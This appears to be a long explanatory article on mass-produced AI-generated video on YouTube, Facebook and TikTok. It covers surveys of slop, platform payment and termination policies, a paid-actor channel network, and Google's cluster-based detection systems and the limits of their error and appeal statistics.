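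Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it was shown. The first 16 contained no slop, but 104 of the 500, or 21 percent, were AI-generated. Press reports called all 104 slop, although Kapwing described them only as AI-generated. Kapwing classed 165 as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that may or may not involve AI. The test used one account with no viewing history, so it is weak evidence of what established viewers see. It is more relevant to new users, whose recommendations have to rely on what is generally popular.

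For the AI Forensics report, Stanusch and colleagues studied search results, because feeds depend heavily on what each person has watched. In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. People fluent in the local languages then examined the top 30 results by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video, but the researchers found only 13 such posts on Instagram.

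The report also found that accounts devoted wholly or mainly to mass-producing AI content had posted more than 80 percent of the AI content in the TikTok results, compared with just over 15 percent in the Instagram results. The TikTok figure suggests that most of the AI content there came from something like a content farm, and only a small part from ordinary users experimenting with new tools.

The sample covers only a few days and a few popular subjects. Mass producers have a strong incentive to attach popular hashtags to their posts, so these searches probably turned up more AI content than an average feed would. Both this study and Kapwing's date from 2025, before the latest price cuts. Better models have since made AI videos harder to recognise by eye, so a repeat of either study today would probably miss more of them.

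### Do extra videos matter if the ranking ignores them?

Extra videos do little harm if nobody sees them. YouTube already hosts billions of videos with almost no audience, and viewers don't notice. On this view, a platform should focus on how many people its recommender system shows farms' videos to, rather than on how many videos farms upload. YouTube seems to lean this way. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised in his annual letter to "reduce the spread of low-quality AI content", as Fortune (2026) reported.

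The economics give this argument some support. Farms compete for a limited amount of viewing, so cheaper production can multiply the number of videos without multiplying the time people spend on them. If operators spent all of the $117 million Kapwing estimated on production, it would pay for 39,000 videos at $3,000 each or about 21 million at $5.50. The second number is more than 500 times larger, but the same amount of viewing could fund either. Upload counts are therefore a bad measure of harm, and views are a better one.

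However, the ranking has to be almost perfect. The farm in the example above gets one hit from every 500 songs, so the recommender system correctly avoids recommending 99.8 percent of its output, and the farm still makes money. If the farm uploads ten times as many songs and the error rate stays the same, it gets ten times as many hits. To keep farm videos at the same share of viewing, the error rate would have to fall each time production grew. The surveys suggest that current systems are far from achieving this, at least for new accounts and popular searches.

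Large numbers of uploads also make the ranking less accurate. A platform estimates how well a new video satisfies viewers from trial showings, and viewers will watch only a limited number of these. Suppose a platform sets aside a billion trial showings a day for 10 million new videos, or 100 each. If farms add another 10 million videos, each video gets 50. For a video that satisfies 40 percent of viewers, the margin of error on the platform's estimate grows from about 10 percentage points to 14. Some good videos by newcomers will score too low and stop being shown, even if the system eventually rejects every farm video. The platform can reduce this problem by giving fewer trials to channels with a poor record, but a farm can start again with a new channel.

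Generating the videos also uses electricity whether or not anyone watches them. Coignion and colleagues estimate that AI video services will consume 724 gigawatt-hours in 2026, or about 100 watt-hours per video once training and idle machines are included. Farms account for an unknown share of this.

Some viewers want these videos. NPR (2025) interviewed a creator named Garilao, whose AI videos had drawn nearly 500 million views and 600,000 subscribers. Comments calling his work slop used to upset him, but now he answers them with a heart because every comment counts as engagement. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that researchers should find out what people use such material for and how a large supply of it will change what they want. If many of Garilao's viewers enjoy his videos, a system that ranks by viewing time and satisfaction will keep recommending them. A platform that wants to show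 fewer of them will then have to override its own measures of what viewers like.

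## What have platforms done about mass-generated video since 2025?

Since 2025, the large platforms have worked mostly on payment and spam, using measures similar to those of the previous decade. None has directly tried to show people fewer videos that they seem to enjoy, which is an awkward thing for a platform to do.

### YouTube renames an old rule

YouTube had long refused to pay for "repetitious content". On July 15, 2025, it renamed the rule "inauthentic content" and made explicit that it covered mass-produced as well as repetitive videos. YouTube called this a minor update and said that such videos had never qualified for payment. The new name is confusing because the rule isn't about fakery or AI as such.

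The rule governs payment only. Until mid-2026, YouTube told creators that a channel could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. That was a reasonable test for farms that reshuffled old songs, because making videos differ used to cost money. In August 2025, some weeks after the renaming, Michigan Public (2025) described a channel called FUNTASTIC YT with dozens of clips of an animated kitten in short misadventures. In one, the kitten asks its father whether it can swim in a pool of rainbow slime, the father turns out to be stuck in the slime up to his neck, and the clip ends. A viewer could presumably tell this clip from the channel's others, as the test required.

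YouTube doesn't appear to have published how many channels lost their income under the renamed rule. Kapwing cites a Guardian analysis of July 2025 figures, in which nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels showed only AI-generated videos. In October, three months after the renaming, Kapwing's own survey found 278 channels that posted only slop on the trending lists, so the rule hadn't kept all such channels off them. The two counts use different lists, so they can't show a trend.

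### The January 2026 letter and the missing channels

In December 2025 YouTube turned to closing channels, terminating two that published AI-made trailers for films, many of which did not exist in that form. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a log of incidents, and its entry *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025) puts the channels' audience at more than 2 million subscribers and a billion views. In January 2025 YouTube had promised to act more firmly against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't deliver, a tactic the reply girls had also used.

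In his annual letter, published on January 21, 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting slop a top priority for the year, as Bloomberg Law's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported. He said YouTube would build on systems that had been "very successful in combatting spam and clickbait". The comparison is only partly apt, because spam and clickbait leave evidence that software can look for, such as fake activity or a thumbnail that doesn't match the video, while a generated nursery rhyme matches its title.

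By the end of the month, 11 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list had disappeared and five more had no videos left, according to Net Influencer. Together, the 16 channels had had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. *YouTube responds after deleting popular “AI slop” channels with millions of subscribers* (Bennett, 2026) counted 11 closed and six emptied, while Tubefilter reported at least 18. Tubefilter may have added the two largest channels to a total that already included them. Roth counted those two separately in *YouTube’s top AI slop channels are disappearing*.

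All of these counts come from outsiders who checked which pages still loaded. YouTube told Yahoo Finance only that it doesn't allow "spam, scams, or other deceptive practices", without mentioning AI, so it seems to have closed the channels under its spam policy and not the July 2025 payment rule. Nervous owners may also have deleted the videos on some of the five emptied channels.

The closures came about two months after Kapwing published its list in November 2025, much as YouTube shut Toy Freaks and other large channels in November 2017 soon after the press had described them. The closures were also uneven. The 16 closed channels held about 16 percent of the subscribers in Kapwing's survey but only 7.5 percent of the views. The most-viewed slop channel, the Indian monkey channel Bandar Apna Dost, still had more than 400 videos online, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough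 on "AI slop"*. Three Minutes Wisdom, whose videos show pets defeating wild animals, had gone from 140 videos to 20. Tubefilter's chart of the 50 most-viewed channels in the world still included several slop producers, among them Riki TV and Rbrain Project.

Liam Curtis, a strategist at Kapwing, thought the loss of two of the five biggest slop channels could be a turning point, but 84 of the 100 channels were still up.

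### Asking viewers whether a video feels like slop

On March 17, 2026, some viewers began to see a new question on YouTube: "Does this feel like AI slop?" They could answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) reports that the question sometimes replaced one about whether a video suited the viewer's search. It resembles the star ratings behind "valued watchtime", but those record whether the viewer liked the video. The new question combines a guess about how the video was made and a judgment of its quality into one number.

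Viewers can give the same answer for different reasons. A fan of Italian Brainrot may answer "extremely" as praise, while someone who dislikes a narrated slideshow may answer "extremely" even if a person spent a week making it. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that creators who never appear on camera were already complaining that YouTube's clean-up penalises them.

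Many users on X suspected that Google would use viewers' ratings of which generated videos look like slop to train a video model whose output doesn't. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* describes the survey as a further layer of detection. YouTube doesn't appear to have explained what it does with the answers, so the suspicion is unconfirmed, and the same data could serve both purposes.

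### Three kinds of video YouTube won't pay for

In July 2026 YouTube rewrote its guidance on inauthentic content, dividing such content into three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas that talk about sensitive topics. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was not a new policy and the rules on payment had not changed, but The Desk, a trade publication, reported it as a new policy that had taken effect.

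Comparing the page before and after the rewrite helps to settle who is right.

| Subject | YouTube's page in June 2026 | YouTube's page after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | The average viewer can clearly tell the videos apart | Each video delivers creative, educational or other value |
| Repeated stories | "Templated storylines" with little narrative | Also characters in the same situation again and again with the same outcome |
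| Shock and distress | Not mentioned outside the children's rules | No pay for series about animals in peril, or for unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock |
| Fake events | Not mentioned among the payment examples | No pay for realistic images of invented deaths or disasters |
| AI experts | Not mentioned | No pay for AI "doctors", lawyers or financial advisers |

YouTube's reviewers may already have been refusing payment on all these grounds, and outsiders can't check. But the published standard has changed considerably. In June, it allowed videos that were clearly different. A month later, difference alone was no longer enough, and creators also had to consider whether their videos had value. The video of the kitten in the slime would probably have met the old standard but is much less likely to meet the new one.

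The second category closely follows the quality principles that YouTube applied to children's channels in 2021, which counted against videos that were hard to follow or sensational. YouTube now holds videos for adults to a similar standard. The third category has no close precedent. The nearest is the 2019 demotion of fake miracle cures, but YouTube judged those by what the speaker claimed. The third category covers any video that presents an artificial person as an expert, whatever the advice. This is much easier to check than a speaker's claims.

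Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, explained the changes in a video for creators. According to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos*, he distinguished people who use AI to improve original work from operators who use it to make many similar videos for advertising money. Channels built on staged animal rescues can lose their income whether or not they use AI. A channel won't necessarily lose its place over a few such videos, because the penalty is for channels with excessive amounts.

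A drawback of the new standard is that YouTube's reviewers must now judge whether videos deliver "creative, educational, or other value," which is a matter of taste. They also have to make that judgment after seeing only a sample of each channel's videos.

### Actors in place of avatars

Some operators had already gotten around rules aimed at artificial presenters by hiring real ones. Global News' *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content* describes content farms that switched from AI narration to human actors after crackdowns. In the best-documented case, from the United States, Tani (2026) followed a network of about a dozen YouTube channels whose hosts posed as independent political commentators, in *Paid actors, AI writing*, published on September 2, 2026. One host, "William", sat at a kitchen table and told viewers about the New York mayor's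 latest panic. He was an actor whose own channel showed advertisements for joint cream and a meat thermometer.

Two researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had noticed that besides covering the same subject, ten of the channels used the same piece of music and seven used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". One channel's links led to another's page. Riddance concluded that the network used actors to escape YouTube's AI labels. The network had drawn more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments in a few months. One channel's audience was 85 percent American and mostly men over 55, according to its analytics.

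The investigation led to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate of the University of Chicago, whose company Virelox advertised for hosts at $26 a video. He says that Virelox is an independent publisher with more than 50 staff and that it uses no artificial anchors. In posts on X, he had earlier boasted of hundreds of "ghost creators" and billions of views a month. The Next Web notes that nobody has audited these promotional claims. In one post, he wrote that he had lost 95 percent of his channels in January and that no single issue would "knock the tower down". Tani doesn't give the year, so the losses may not be from the purge of January 2026.

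His calm makes sense given the costs and revenue. Forcing a farm to hire people does raise its costs, since a $26 fee is nearly five times the cost of a generated three-minute song. But at $2.75 to $3.85 per thousand American views, the farm recovers the fee after 7,000 to 9,500 views. One of William's videos had 474,000 views, which would be worth roughly $1,300 to $1,800 at those rates. A rule that targets artificial faces therefore costs this kind of farm a modest sum per video, and the farm gets a presenter whom viewers trust more.

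The day after the story appeared, YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that the article named and seven related ones, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). The seven extra channels are encouraging because they show that YouTube can find related channels once someone gives it a starting point. But that starting point came from a reporter and two researchers, after the channels had been running since at least the spring.

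A month earlier, Semafor had also asked YouTube about New York Reports, a channel that claimed banks and shops were fleeing the city, and several similar accounts. YouTube then confirmed that it had removed them under its spam policy. New York Reports had begun with an artificial presenter and later switched to what sounded like a human narrator. Staff of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told Semafor that they had worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube removed through a program that detects unauthorised use of a person's face. That program does not help against videos that show no real person, such as cartoons.

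A young man who followed whatever got views seems to have been behind the network that Tani traced, though Newsom's allies had wondered whether a foreign power was behind the videos. One of the hosts whom Riddance tracked, known as "Felmon", attacked President Trump on one channel until May. A few weeks after that channel stopped posting, he was attacking Democrats on New York Reports. Chan denies any connection to New York Reports.

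### Did people watch less of it?

Nobody outside the companies knows whether total viewing of mass-generated video fell after the removals. The 16 removed channels had 4.7 billion views, but that figure counts only past viewing. The recommender system would have shown their audiences other videos afterward, quite possibly similar ones.

The limited evidence suggests that other channels replaced those removed. Two months after the removals, DFRLab described the network of AI war-news channels with nearly 2 billion views. The paid actors had their most successful months after that. Neither case comes from a representative sample, and a journalist looking for surviving farms will always find some. Still, if the removals had substantially reduced content farming, big new networks should have been harder to find.

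Kapwing's comparison of TikTok and YouTube doesn't establish whether YouTube's measures worked. Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and found that 294 of the first 500 videos were AI-made, against 104 of 500 on YouTube. TechStory attributes the gap to YouTube's stricter payment rules and early detection. But the YouTube figure comes from Kapwing's original test, which used data from October 2025, before the removals and the new guidance, so it can't show their effect. The two platforms may also have differed just as much before July 2025.

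Repeating the same test on YouTube would help, though one new account is a small sample. Public view counts have been less useful for this since YouTube redefined a view in August 2026. Facebook is even harder to study. Weedon and colleagues note that in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts.

YouTube could test whether its measures work. It already publishes an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its content rules, but this leaves out most slop, which breaks none. The company could also calculate the share of viewing that went to channels it later closed or stopped paying. A falling share would be good evidence that the measures reduce the spread of slop, as Mohan promised they would.

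### Facebook and TikTok

Meta announced its main measure in July 2025, within days of YouTube's renaming. Accounts that repeatedly reposted other people's videos, photos or text without adding anything meaningful would temporarily lose access to Facebook's payment programs, and Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people. It would also reduce the reach of any copies of videos its software detected. Meta said that in the first half of 2025 it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators and acted against 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement.

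Penalising a whole account for a few of its posts follows Facebook's 2016 clickbait rule, and demoting copied content follows Google's use of Panda against text farms. Demoting copies makes sense against the farms in Kosovo and North Macedonia, which relied on reusing popular content. It doesn't catch generated videos, because there is no earlier version to match. The teenager in Burkina Faso who made a video about an invented coup in France had copied nobody, and Meta refused to take it down even after the French president objected.

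His later career shows that creators can make money without relying on the platform's payments. Publicity from the affair took his page past 279,000 followers, and he began selling lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour, so a single lesson brought in more than the €7 he had earned from the coup video. Facebook's payment programs exclude dozens of countries, and Weedon and colleagues report that creators there advise one another to open accounts through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in Europe or North America. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe a growing industry of middlemen who teach others to make money from slop.

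TikTok relies more on conditions for payment. When it launched its Creator Rewards Program in 2024, it required at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, and it paid only for original videos longer than a minute. The follower requirement resembles YouTube's 2018 entry requirement but is higher. The one-minute minimum builds on the idea of watch time, and farms can meet it in the same way, by joining nine or ten generated clips of average length. TikTok's guidelines also keep unoriginal videos out of its main feed, but they have the same gap as Meta's rule. Judging by Kapwing's 294 videos out of 500, these conditions have not stopped AI video from dominating what new users see.

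### Companies that sell the tools

The platforms that promise less slop are also making it easier to produce. YouTube CEO Neal Mohan reported that more than a million channels had used the platform's AI tools in December 2025 alone, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). The letter that made cutting slop a priority also promised creators tools to generate Shorts with an artificial version of themselves, according to eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority*. Mohan told Wired that a video made 75 percent with AI is no better or worse than one made 5 percent with it, and that what matters is whether a human did something original. This position is defensible, but it is also the only one that lets Google keep selling video models.

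Meta has gone further by releasing Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that such content would define the third era of social media, after posts from friends and then videos from creators. Meta does, however, penalise accounts for reposting other people's clips.

It is doubtful that people want feeds of only generated video. The most direct test was OpenAI's Sora app, which offered nothing else. Weedon and colleagues report that its users peaked at around a million and then fell below 500,000, while the app cost about $1 million a day to run. OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026, six months after release, and a $1 billion partnership with Disney ended too. Generated videos seem to do best when a feed mixes them with videos that people made. If so, platforms have a reason to tolerate a good deal of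 slop in their main feeds, where people will watch it.

Platforms also earn money when people watch slop, though less than critics imply. YouTube keeps 45 percent of the advertising revenue from long videos. If Kapwing's generous estimate of $117 million a year for the 278 channels were right, YouTube's share would be around $100 million, a small fraction of its roughly $36 billion in advertising revenue in 2024. Losing advertisers over slop could cost it far more. Tubefilter reported that some had threatened to withdraw in 2025 unless YouTube cleaned up, and The Desk noted that YouTube now competes with television networks for advertising budgets. On balance, YouTube probably gains financially from removing the most visible slop, which is roughly what it has done. It has much less financial reason to pursue farms that no advertiser has noticed.

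Google's conflict of interest is strongest in children's video, because it has invested in Animaj, a studio that makes children's programmes with AI. Google owns only a stake, although a campaigner interviewed by Fortune called the deal a purchase. The stake still creates a conflict because YouTube's reviewers decide which children's channels are too confusing or repetitive to be paid, and some of those channels compete with Animaj for the same toddlers.

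## Can enforcement at scale catch farms without punishing ordinary creators?

A reporter and two outside researchers gave YouTube its starting point for closing the paid-actor network. Outsiders can't do that for every farm, so software has to find most of them, and software that closes channels in bulk will also close some honest ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many farms the software catches and how many honest channels it closes, and platforms rarely publish either number.

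### Why judging one video at a time fails

Checking videos one by one works when the video itself shows the violation. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports that YouTube removed 9.5 million individual videos in one quarter, probably the last of 2024. Software flagged 97 percent of them first, and 80 percent had ten views or fewer when YouTube took them down. More than half broke the child safety rules.

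Spam accounted for only about 94,000 of those videos, or 1 percent. In the same quarter YouTube closed 4.8 million channels, 87 percent of them for spam, misleading content or scams. The closures removed another 54 million videos. YouTube was already enforcing its spam rules almost entirely by closing whole channels.

The usual tool for recognising copies is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. YouTube uses hashes to block new uploads of videos it has already removed. This works against a farm that posts the same clip on ten channels, but a generative tool produces a new file every time. If Button Rhymes generates 500 versions of its bus song, each with a different bus and different weather, none of their hashes will match, and each version will look harmless on its own.

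News farms pose a similar problem. On January 2, 2026, Expert News, a channel in the war-news network that DFRLab described, posted a video claiming that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. A reviewer who has only that video must find out what happened at the port, but one who can see the whole network, with its artificial presenters and machine-written scripts, has good evidence of a farm without checking the claim.

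### How Google's cluster system works

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and other Google engineers, describes the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), software that judges groups of channels.

One component looks for accounts that probably share an operator or a script. Google keeps the exact signals secret, but the engineers mention the timing of accounts' activity, their API use and metadata left by generative tools. Older research on fake accounts used shared IP addresses and devices as signals.

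Another component scores what the accounts publish. It converts scripts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so rewording a script doesn't hide the template. It also looks for visual traces of AI generation that recur across channels. The system treats a group as suspect only if its accounts appear strongly related and publish similar synthetic material.

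Two models then examine the suspected channels in turn. A multimodal model condenses frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary that covers recurring title words, upload pace and how soon the channel began uploading. A large language model (the paper's example is Gemini 2.0 Flash) then uses the summaries to judge each channel as a whole. Working from text costs far less than analysing every video again.

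The engineers specialise the language model with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They also use software that automatically improves the model's instructions. Both methods should let Google respond quickly when a new video generator appears, but the engineers had too few labelled examples from the latest generators, such as Sora and Kling, to test this properly.

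If the score is above a high threshold, the system enforces the rules automatically. It also automatically approves channels that look clearly acceptable and sends ambiguous ones to human experts. Google doesn't publish the thresholds. The model's decisions expire periodically so that the platform doesn't act on outdated judgments.

Mathur and colleagues report these results for the content model.

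| Type of generated content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice stories, such as racy ones | Enforce | 95% | 83% |
| Synthetic voice stories | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sex and nudity | Enforce | 95% | 68% |
| Sex and nudity | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approve | 72% | 95% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged. For every 100 items that break the rule on sex and nudity, the system catches 68 and wrongly flags three or four acceptable items. It misses the other 32 or leaves them to human reviewers. The engineers chose high thresholds, accepting more misses in return for fewer wrongful penalties.

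Precision for approvals is the share of approved items that deserved approval, so 28 of every 100 automatic approvals in the child-safety category were wrong. This is the weakest figure in the table, and it is in the category where a missed violation does the most harm.

Estimating the share of gory videos that would get through requires knowing how common they were in the test data, which the engineers don't report. If half the test videos were gory, the system approved about 37 percent of the gory ones. On a live platform where only one video in a hundred is gory, more than 99 percent of the system's approvals would be correct, but it would still let through 37 percent of the gory videos.

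A platform might find something to object to in a single video of any of the three types. The table has no evidence about the dull, harmless songs that most children's farms make.

### Three versions of one paper

Google has published three accounts of S-CTS under the same title, but only one describes it as in use. That abstract, by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), describes S-CTS as "deployed at a major Online Video Platform" and reports that it terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. The full paper by Mathur and colleagues and another abstract by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe it only as "designed for" online video platforms. The Liu, Tan and Liu abstract describes sorting suspects but doesn't mention any terminations.

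Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) notes that Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* advises readers to treat the paper as published research, not as a confirmed description of YouTube's systems. Still, the full paper includes a six-month operational record and an overturn rate below 1 percent. Decisions can be overturned only if someone acted on them, so the system was probably deployed.

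If the platform is YouTube, S-CTS's 130,000 channels would be about 2 percent of six months' closures at the 2025 pace. YouTube closed about 12 million channels that year, mostly for spam, scams and other deceptive practices, according to Creator Handbook.

Liu, Tan and Liu tested their version on 16,250 candidate channels a week, across six types of abuse. They report that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 2,000 legitimate channels, a false positive rate below 0.05 percent. The system sorted 74 percent of cases automatically and saved more than 1,100 hours of review a week. That works out to about five and a half minutes of human review per channel, which is little time to decide whether somebody keeps a business.

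The accuracy figures in the different versions can't describe the same decisions. Closing 130,000 channels in six months means closing about 5,000 a week, and at 95 percent precision about 250 of those closures would be mistakes. But a false positive rate below 0.05 percent allows at most eight mistakes among 16,250 candidates. Most likely, the 95 percent describes the content model alone, while the lower error rate describes the whole system, including the test for related accounts. If so, that test removes most of the content model's mistakes, but Google hasn't published data that would confirm this.

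### SAFE, an automated investigator

Some farms vary their videos enough to escape software that looks for repetition. For these farms, *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a companion system, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), that imitates a human analyst investigating a suspicious group of channels.

A coordinating program, the root agent, receives the group of channels and assigns the work to three other agents. One maps the connections between the channels. Another examines devices and timing, and might report that every channel uses the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds. The last examines the content. The root agent checks their reports and gives a verdict. If the evidence is inconclusive, a human analyst takes over with the material already collected.

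The content agent looks for videos that break existing rules and for videos that violate only the "spirit" of the policy. Farms deliberately stay just inside the written rules, so this could help a platform notice gaps in them, which the engineers say the agent reports for further review. Closing channels for violating only the spirit of the policy would be harder to justify, because creators can't follow unwritten rules.

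Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in the abstract of the same paper that early deployment shortened investigations, but the full paper gives no numbers and lists only the measures the team will use. Accuracy, for example, will be the share of cases in which SAFE agrees with a human analyst, so a mistake they share will count as a success.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

An overturn rate below 1 percent doesn't mean that S-CTS is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, because many owners of wrongly closed channels may never appeal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system examines 10,000 suspicious channels, of which 2,000 are farms and 8,000 are honest. It closes 1,360 farms and 72 honest channels. Of the 72 honest owners, 12 appeal and 10 win. Another 58 appeals come from farms, and all of them fail. The overturn rate is 10 of 1,432 closures, or 0.7 percent, but 72 of those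 closures, or 5 percent, were wrong.

| Question | Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of farms did the system close? | Recall | 1,360 ÷ 2,000 | 68% |
| What share of closed channels were farms? | Precision | 1,360 ÷ 1,432 | 95% |
| What share of honest channels did it close? | False positive rate | 72 ÷ 8,000 | 0.9% |
| What share of closures did the platform reverse? | Overturn rate, all closures | 10 ÷ 1,432 | 0.7% |
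| What share of appeals succeeded? | Overturn rate, appeals only | 10 ÷ 70 | 14% |

The platform could truthfully announce an overturn rate below 1 percent, even though one closure in twenty was wrong. The other 62 honest owners either never appealed or lost their appeals, so their cases count as correct decisions. The platform could lower the rate further by making appeals harder, while closing just as many honest channels.

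YouTube's reinstatement rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from appeals or from all removals. In the same quarter of 9.5 million video removals, creators appealed 482,453 and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, according to Google's *Appeals*. That is 15 percent of the appeals but 0.8 percent of the removals. Mathur and colleagues don't say whether they divided by appeals or by all closures. If they used all closures, their rate of below 1 percent is about the same as YouTube's for ordinary video removals.

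The true share of mistaken removals in that quarter was probably between 0.8 and 15 percent, and closer to the low end, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. The figures cover only individual videos, so they are weak evidence about farms, which YouTube mostly removes by closing whole channels.

Earlier figures had the same pattern. In a quarter that Tubefilter covered in March 2020, creators appealed 1.9 percent of removals and won 22 percent of their appeals. Matt Koval, then YouTube's liaison to creators, argued that a very high success rate would suggest many errors and a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected them. The rate does depend on both how often YouTube makes errors and how often it corrects them, so it can't measure either one.

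A better method would be to have independent reviewers examine a random sample of closed channels, including those whose owners never appealed. YouTube's published estimate of views on rule-breaking videos is no substitute because it excludes spam.

### Mistakes by people and by software

Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when a platform hires them quickly. YouTube was adding moderators after the 2017 children's scandal when a gunman attacked a school in Parkland, Florida, on February 14, 2018. Some moderators then mistakenly removed videos and channels belonging to right-wing and pro-gun producers, according to Fortune's *YouTube's New Moderators Mistakenly Pull Right-Wing Channels* (2018). YouTube said newer staff "may misapply some of our policies" and promised to restore the videos. It didn't say which removals were mistakes, so some of the people who complained may have broken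 YouTube's rules.

At about the same time, YouTube's software made the opposite error and promoted a video whose title suggested that a survivor of the shooting was a paid actor. The screening system misclassified the video because it contained footage from a reputable news source.

In October 2024 YouTube wrongly closed some channels for spam. It notified the owners that it had reviewed their content and found "severe or repeated violations", according to PhoneArena's *YouTube starts restoring accounts, playlists, and channels accidentally removed by a "bug"*. On October 4 YouTube announced that it had reinstated all the channels and restored access to services such as YouTube TV, TweakTown reported. Some users were still missing their playlists.

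Two cases from late 2025 are more directly relevant to judging groups. YouTube closed the channel of Enderman, a technology YouTuber with 350,000 subscribers, after linking it to a channel with three copyright strikes. He had no apparent connection to that channel, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, and YouTube later reinstated him. In the other case, somebody copied a video by a creator called SplashPlate, and YouTube closed SplashPlate's channel as if he had done the copying. Finding that two videos match is easier than working out who made the original. YouTube upheld the decision by email, then reversed it after a further human review, according to Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*.

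Creators who never appear on camera have a different complaint. Constantin reported in June 2026 that YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts who show their faces, even though people make these faceless videos entirely by hand. Such a preference would hurt the makers of narrated explainers and ambient videos most. Creators are worried, but no outsider has measured the preference, so it is unclear how many have lost viewers. A face would also be a poor sign that a video was handmade, since the paid-actor network had real faces and AI-written scripts.

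### Does requiring a cluster protect honest creators?

Mathur and colleagues' main defence against such mistakes is that S-CTS mostly targets coordinated groups. A hobbyist who uploads strange AI videos to a single channel isn't part of one and should be safe.

The defence has a sound statistical basis. If YouTube ran a content model with the example's 0.9 percent false positive rate on all 3 million channels in its Partner Program, and nearly all of them were honest, it would wrongly flag about 27,000. If the system first set aside every channel without close relatives, and only 5 percent of honest channels remained, the number would fall to about 1,350. A general model wrongly flags far fewer channels when it examines only those already suspicious for another reason.

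But all 1,350 would belong to people who run more than one channel. Jim Louderback, a former chief executive of the creator convention VidCon, made this objection in *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED.. Don't Get caught!* in July 2026. He called the system good news for individual creators and a "HUGE red flag" for larger studios, podcast networks, children's media companies and businesses that translate videos. These companies use shared templates, synchronised schedules and common infrastructure because publishing this way is efficient.

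A respectable studio might translate its nursery songs into 12 languages and give each language its own channel. If a scheduling tool uploads all 12 versions at once from the same office, under translations of the same title, the studio looks like a farm on timing, infrastructure and text similarity. It may look more like one than Button Rhymes does, because a careful farm has a reason to hide that it owns all its channels and an honest studio doesn't. Mathur and colleagues discuss the risk to individual artists who use AI, but they don't discuss studios.

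The clusters in the "deployed" abstract were also small, averaging 2.6 channels (130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters). If each cluster had at least two channels, at least 20,000 of them were pairs. Many ordinary creators have a second channel for outtakes or livestreams, so the cluster requirement protects fewer people than it may seem to. S-CTS also requires similar synthetic content, which should protect most of them. Enderman had no such protection, because YouTube's rule against evading a ban requires only a link between channels.

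Louderback noted that even a 1 percent overturn rate would mean about 500 clusters, and that the figure excludes studios that gave up or lost their appeals. The reversals Google reports therefore cover at most about 500 clusters, but the number of mistakes could be higher.

Farms will also adapt to cluster enforcement. They can make their videos less alike or their accounts less obviously connected. Both take effort, and accounts that share nothing are more expensive to run, so cluster enforcement raises costs that cheap video generation had lowered. However, it most easily catches careless farms and studios that operate openly. Evidence that channels belong together is therefore a good way to find suspects but a weak reason to close them. The decision to close a channel has to rest on its content, and nobody has published evidence that software can judge the content of harmless songs.

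### Appeals

An owner can appeal a channel's termination once, within a year. After creators complained in early November 2025 that rejections were arriving within minutes, YouTube reviewed hundreds of their public posts and the channels concerned. It upheld all but a handful of the terminations, PPC Land reported. People who complain in public ought to include many of those with a good case, so this is some evidence that YouTube is usually right, although it was reviewing its own decisions.

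Public attention seems to help creators get enforcement decisions reversed. Search Engine Journal described reversals that followed posts on X and suggested that X can serve as a second route of appeal. Creators without followers have much less access to this route.

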